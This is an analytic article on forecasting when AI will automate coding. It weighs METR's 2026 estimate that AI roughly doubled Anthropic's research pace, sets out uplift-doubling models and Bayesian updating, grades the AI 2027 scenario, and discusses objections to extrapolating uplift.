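| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise it) |

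Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the 1.4x figure an important limitation. METR gives two interpretations of it. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, some of its later speed came from catching up, and 1.4x is closer to the truth. If rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores are too high and 1.4x is too low.

Public models' scores leave more room for doubt. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year since GPT-5. These three scores show hardly any acceleration. But the best public score was only 161 in August 2026, so most of the rise since GPT-5 came in the autumn, which would fit with stronger internal models reaching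 customers. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds models, and this alone can make scores from different months differ by a few points.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With unreleased models included, Mowshowitz thinks it is no longer plausible that Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same, though someone could argue this from the public models alone.

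METR is confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, and the researchers were using far more AI than a year earlier. METR's best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026.

The 1.7x speed-up used by Lifland and colleagues comes from that share. If the pace is 2x and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2x without AI, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. If the pace were 1.4x, the same share would put AI's contribution at about 1.3x, slightly above the 1.2x that Greenblatt estimated for April.

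The polls of employees deserve little weight here. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in an informal chat poll, and because one person's productivity gain does not mean an equal gain for the company.

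The timing is better evidence, and it limits how much of the change AI can explain. Anthropic rated Claude's share of the work of building models across 378 kinds of task. It counted Claude as leading a task when Claude did most of it and a person approved the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, and fully automated none of it. The faster trend had begun in late 2025, when Claude was only assisting, so something else probably started it. METR likewise thinks that other causes played a large role at that stage and that AI's share grew later.

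A bigger training run could be one of those causes. The newsletter Scheme, cited by Globaia, argues that a one-time improvement fits the data as well as a process in which each gain speeds up the next, and that AI's real effect could be 1.2x to 1.5x. The continued rise after Mythos Preview is evidence against a single jump, but not against two or three in the same year. Another year of scores would help settle this, because the trend would return to about 15 points a year if the jumps stopped.

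METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may have risen faster than the ability to do messier work. The earlier pace, which METR measured from March 2024, may also have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic's public statements seem to have been too cautious. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

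METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that revealing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. An independent group has seen the data, which was not the case for the MIT paper, but the public cannot repeat the analysis.

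METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration. It saw no sign that a shortage of new methods, data, or chips for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

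## Turning uplift into a date and weighing the indicators together

A forecaster who accepts METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research still has to estimate when AI will be able to do the work alone. To forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive, the AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate the growth of uplift until it reaches the level an AC would provide.

### The three-parameter model

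The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only the gain from AI. An engineer with an uplift of 1.5x gets an extra half-day of work out of each day. After one doubling the gain is a full extra day, which is an uplift of 2x, and after another it is two extra days, or 3x. The time until the AC is

*months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))*

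where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the coding uplift at leading AI companies was 2x, that it would be 20x at the AC, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues arrive at May 2028. Each later row of the table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs.

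| Input | Doublings | Months | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |
| Uplift at the AC 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

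The end point matters least, and present uplift matters most when it is close to 1x. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x would be hard to detect in most studies, yet it moves the date by almost a year.

Kokotajlo chose 2x by weighing several estimates. He treated the 1.04x from METR's repeat trial as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research work, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

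To estimate the doubling time, the group compared two surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The spring 2026 survey gave 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x grew 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier capability trend. On that trend, an equally capable model would have taken about a year to arrive, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think uplift is growing more slowly.

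This estimate depends heavily on the low starting figure of 1.25x. Anthropic's larger survey in August 2025 found an average uplift of 1.5x. Growth from 1.5x to 4x is only a sixfold increase in the gain, which would make the doubling time about five months after the same correction. Constant exaggeration would make the gain's growth look smaller than it was. If people always claim 1.2 times their true uplift, the true figures behind 1.25x and 4x were 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain grew 56-fold rather than 12-fold. The bias cancels out in the ratio of two uplifts, but not in the ratio of two gains, because the gain is the uplift minus 1.

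Running the model backwards is one way to test its inputs. Kokotajlo's figures imply an uplift of about 1.1x in spring 2025 and 1.2x that August. METR's trials found 0.84x in the first half of 2025 and between 1.04x and 1.22x from August. With a doubling time of ten months, the model would give 1.3x and 1.4x for those dates, which fits the trials less well. So if uplift is now about 2x, it has probably grown fast. The check is rough because METR's developers worked on open-source projects and not at AI companies. No doubling time can reproduce the 0.84x, because doubling a loss never produces a gain.

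### Combining uplift with revenue and time horizon

In the group's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as models improve, and uplift rises as people have fewer tasks left to do. If people spend no time on the tasks that AI does, uplift is 1 divided by the share left to people, so automating half the work gives 2x and automating 95% gives 20x.

Uplift grows almost exponentially at first and then faster as the AC approaches, because automating the last few tasks makes a large difference. Going from 95% to 97.5% automation doubles uplift from 20x to 40x. The full model also allows for AI speeding up the growth of effective compute, and for slower growth in staff or data centers.

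The remaining unknown is how capable an AI must be to count as an AC. The group estimates this in three ways. A forecaster can guess the leading company's revenue at that point, or the time horizon an AC would need, and extend the trend to that value. With the third, the uplift method, the forecaster enters today's uplift and doubling time, and the model calculates the required capability.

The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, mainly because its value at the AC is clearest. The uplift trend also seems closer to a plain exponential, which leaves less to guess about its shape. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and measures coding ability more directly than revenue does. One reader of the August forecast trusted the revenue anchor least, because sales can keep rising through wider adoption and vendor financing.

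The group combines the three methods in a weighted mixture, which averages their probabilities instead of their dates. Suppose uplift has a weight of 50% and gives a 60% chance of an AC by the end of 2028, while revenue and time horizon have weights of 25% each and give chances of 50% and 30%. The combined chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 30%, or 50%. Averaging probabilities preserves the chance that some methods give to much later dates, which averaging the median dates would hide.

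All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he was struck that the methods agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident in his forecast.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one person chose all the inputs. If someone who already expects an AC around 2028 is asked how much revenue the leading company will have when the AC arrives, they may well give the revenue they expect in 2028. Extending the revenue trend to that figure will then give 2028. The same can happen unintentionally with time horizon and uplift. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased in this way. Its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift figures.

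The three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake in it would move all three dates together. A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each method without knowing the others' answers. The forecasters agree much less closely than Kokotajlo's methods do. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the AC were more than two years apart, and Halstead's, January 2029, was in between.

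### Checking progress against AI 2027

Another way to get a date is to write down a detailed forecast, wait, and measure how fast events are following it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027, with many figures that anyone could later check. The date of any milestone in the scenario can then be adjusted for the actual pace:

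*adjusted date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) ÷ pace*

By the group's calculation, the AC arrives at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 21 months after publication. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put the AC around the end of 2027. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. That range gives dates from March to October 2027. A pace of 60% would give early 2028.

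Some of the rise from 65% came from a change in method. By August the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions, and had begun grading uplift from public models separately from uplift inside the companies.

A single pace also hides large differences between measures. In the first grading, uplift scored only 17%. Responding to a discussion on the AI blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers explained that the score was low mostly because the AI Futures Project had changed its mind about where uplift started. The group wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down, and it had overestimated uplift in early 2025.

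For example, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.9x over some period, while true uplift rose from 1.0x to 1.4x. Measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.3x, uplift rose by 0.1 instead of 0.6, or 17% of the scenario's pace. Measured from the true starting point, it rose by 0.4, or 67% of the scenario's pace. Both figures are legitimate, since AI was less useful than the scenario assumed, but only the 67% describes how fast uplift was growing.

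Revenue was ahead of the scenario's predictions. The group's largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. Public attention is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who wants a date should probably leave it out of the average. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, but as far as the group knew, this had not happened.

A more basic problem is that good grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions are weak evidence about 2027. Up to mid-2026, the scenario mostly continued existing trends. Its startling predictions come later, when AI automates its own development and progress speeds up. A forecaster who expected the trends to continue without accelerating would have done about as well on the early predictions.

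METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 was the first strong evidence about the later part. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the scenario's dates had seemed too early, but by November reality was ahead of it on this measure, which matters most for what happens next.

### How the dates have moved

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder than the AC, was 2030. By the end of that year, his median for the AC was early 2032. Newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecasts, and AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

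Some confusion was understandable, because 2027 was the year the scenario's writers thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not their median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year. Someone who compared 2027 with a later median would see a delay even if the forecast had not changed.

The medians for the AC have since moved earlier:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
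|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the April revision mostly to faster progress in coding. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and several new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the group decided that month to forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, though some members had already been assuming this.

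In November the group revised its forecasts much further. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027, Mowshowitz reports, and the members put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Under Greenblatt's rule, METR's central estimate implies a labor uplift of about 3.7x. If the three-parameter model starts from that uplift in late October and keeps Kokotajlo's other inputs, it puts the AC around the end of 2027, about five months earlier than it did in August. The group now expects the SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027, so it must also expect uplift to grow faster than those inputs assume. If the gain doubled every three months, the AC would arrive in July 2027.

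METR's lower estimate of Anthropic's pace is 1.4x. If AI supplied the same share of that speed-up, Greenblatt's rule implies a labor uplift of roughly 2x. Kokotajlo had already assumed that uplift in August, so he would have had no reason to change it.

The forecast is even more sensitive to whether the acceleration continues. Cotra pointed out that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For illustration, suppose the past 12 months brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last. The next steps would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, for a total of 12 months. If each step instead took 80% as long as the last, the total would be four years, and one year of data is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

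Repeated revisions in one direction can mean that forecasters react too slowly. If a forecast already reflects all the evidence, its next revision should be about as likely to go later as earlier, because a forecaster who could predict the direction would revise now. The group's last three revisions all brought its dates forward, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only mild evidence of underreaction. Mowshowitz thinks that many forecasters should have updated earlier, but worries that some are now overreacting.

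### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters can guard against both errors by deciding how they will respond to a result before they see it. In April 2026, for example, Greenblatt said that a true 4x uplift at Anthropic would cut the median time until an AC from about four years to 1.3, and until full parity with human AI researchers from five years to 2.5. Because Greenblatt specified the kind of uplift and the size of the change in advance, it would be hard to explain the result away later.

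It also helps to locate disagreements. Greenblatt's estimate for research engineering at the time was 1.75x. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, that would put the AC 23 months away, about half of the four years Greenblatt forecast. To get four years, the gain would have to double about every ten months, so the two forecasters disagree more about how fast uplift grows than about its present level.

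Forecasters who would shorten their timelines if they saw strong evidence must, to be consistent, lengthen them at least slightly if they see weak evidence instead. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of an AC within two years, would raise that to 70% on learning that uplift was 4x, and thinks there is a 5% chance of learning this. If the forecaster learns that uplift is not 4x, the chance should fall to (25% − 5% × 70%) ÷ 95%, or about 23%. The change is small because the forecaster already expected that result.

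Anthropic's slower third quarter, when revenue grew 47%, is a good case for trying this on revenue. If an early AC means one that arrives before the forecaster's median date, the starting odds are even. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely quarterly growth below 50% would be if AC arrives early and if it doesn't.

Two of Anthropic's last four quarters were that slow, in a year when its revenue rose 12.3x. Slow quarters seem to be common even during very fast growth, so it is reasonable to assume a 50% chance of one if the AC comes early. If the AC comes late, growth should be slower on average, so the assumed chance rises to 60%. The odds of an early AC become 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83 to 1, which lowers the probability of an early AC from 50% to 45%.

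| Chance of a slow quarter if the AC comes early | Chance if it comes late | Probability of an early AC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 40% | 80% | 33% |

The last row depends on believing that a slow quarter is twice as likely if the AC comes late. That is hard to defend because a chip shortage can hold back sales, and a company close to an AC would be short of chips too.

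A five-point fall moves the date very little. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, the probability of an AC rose from 10% to 50% over ten months and then took 29 months to reach 90%. It was therefore rising by 1.4 to 4 points a month around the median, so the slow quarter would delay his median by one to three months. By comparison, lowering the present uplift from 2x to 1.2x delays the AC by a year.

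By the standard Kokotajlo set in December 2025, the quarter was not evidence for longer timelines, because its annualized growth was still above 4x. A forecaster who had already counted the spring's rapid growth should also count the slower quarter, but should not restart the forecast from the latest figure every three months.

The same evidence should change some people's forecasts more than others'. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that one year of predictions that overshot is not a strong reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views. Individuals may have more reason to, since people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid gains and still have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. For them, a high score is almost as likely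 on long timelines as on short ones, so it hardly changes their forecast.

### Objections to extrapolating uplift

The most fundamental objection is that uplift measures people working with AI, while an AC works without people. A reader of the August forecast pointed out that any multiplier on human coders gives nothing when there are no human coders. Suppose AI does 95% of coding and the remaining 5% needs a person. Uplift is then 20x, the level that Kokotajlo associates with an AC, but a company still could not finish any project without engineers.

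The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that the S-curve of automation would level off above 100% if extended, so AI eventually takes over every task. If it levelled off at 99%, uplift could reach 100x and the AC would never arrive. The group finds it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important part of coding, which seems right over decades. But the model has to be right about the next few years, and present uplift is weak evidence about how long the last few tasks will take. As uplift rises, direct tests of whether agents can finish large projects alone should therefore get more weight than the model gives them.

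The data are also thin. The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys that asked different groups of people about their own productivity. The reported gain doubled 3.6 times between the two surveys, and the forecast requires another 4.25 doublings. Extending a trend beyond the data is risky even when the measurements are good, and in METR's first trial people could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

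Unknown bottlenecks are a third problem. Halstead suspects that coding may come to depend less on technical skill than on whether AIs judge their own work accurately and do what people intend. Poor reliability of this kind has already held uplift down, so the past trend partly reflects it. But if technical skill improves quickly and reliability slowly, reliability will increasingly limit uplift, which will grow more slowly than before. Lifland adds that AI companies may run short of good training data, whereas the model assumes that data will improve in step with methods.

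In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI's performance on real work already lags behind forecasts, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear right answers.

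This challenge is serious because it uses a frontier company's records of actual work. It also fits METR's warning that its finding about Anthropic covers only tasks that are easy to check. But four months is a short series too, and staff may hand over harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the models, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. If Anthropic published the same figures as OpenAI, forecasters could see whether its faster benchmark progress had made its models better at everyday research.

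Much of the procedure is personal judgment, which can change without new evidence. One forecaster, commenting on the April update, first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at the numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Lifland and Halstead adjust the model's output to account for these problems. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. In 2025, for example, he chose 2030 for the superhuman coder, although the model then in use gave December 2028. Halstead mostly spreads the probability out. His inputs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. METR's report three months later was evidence that AI was moving faster than either expected, so an allowance for unknown errors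 should leave room for early dates as well as late ones.
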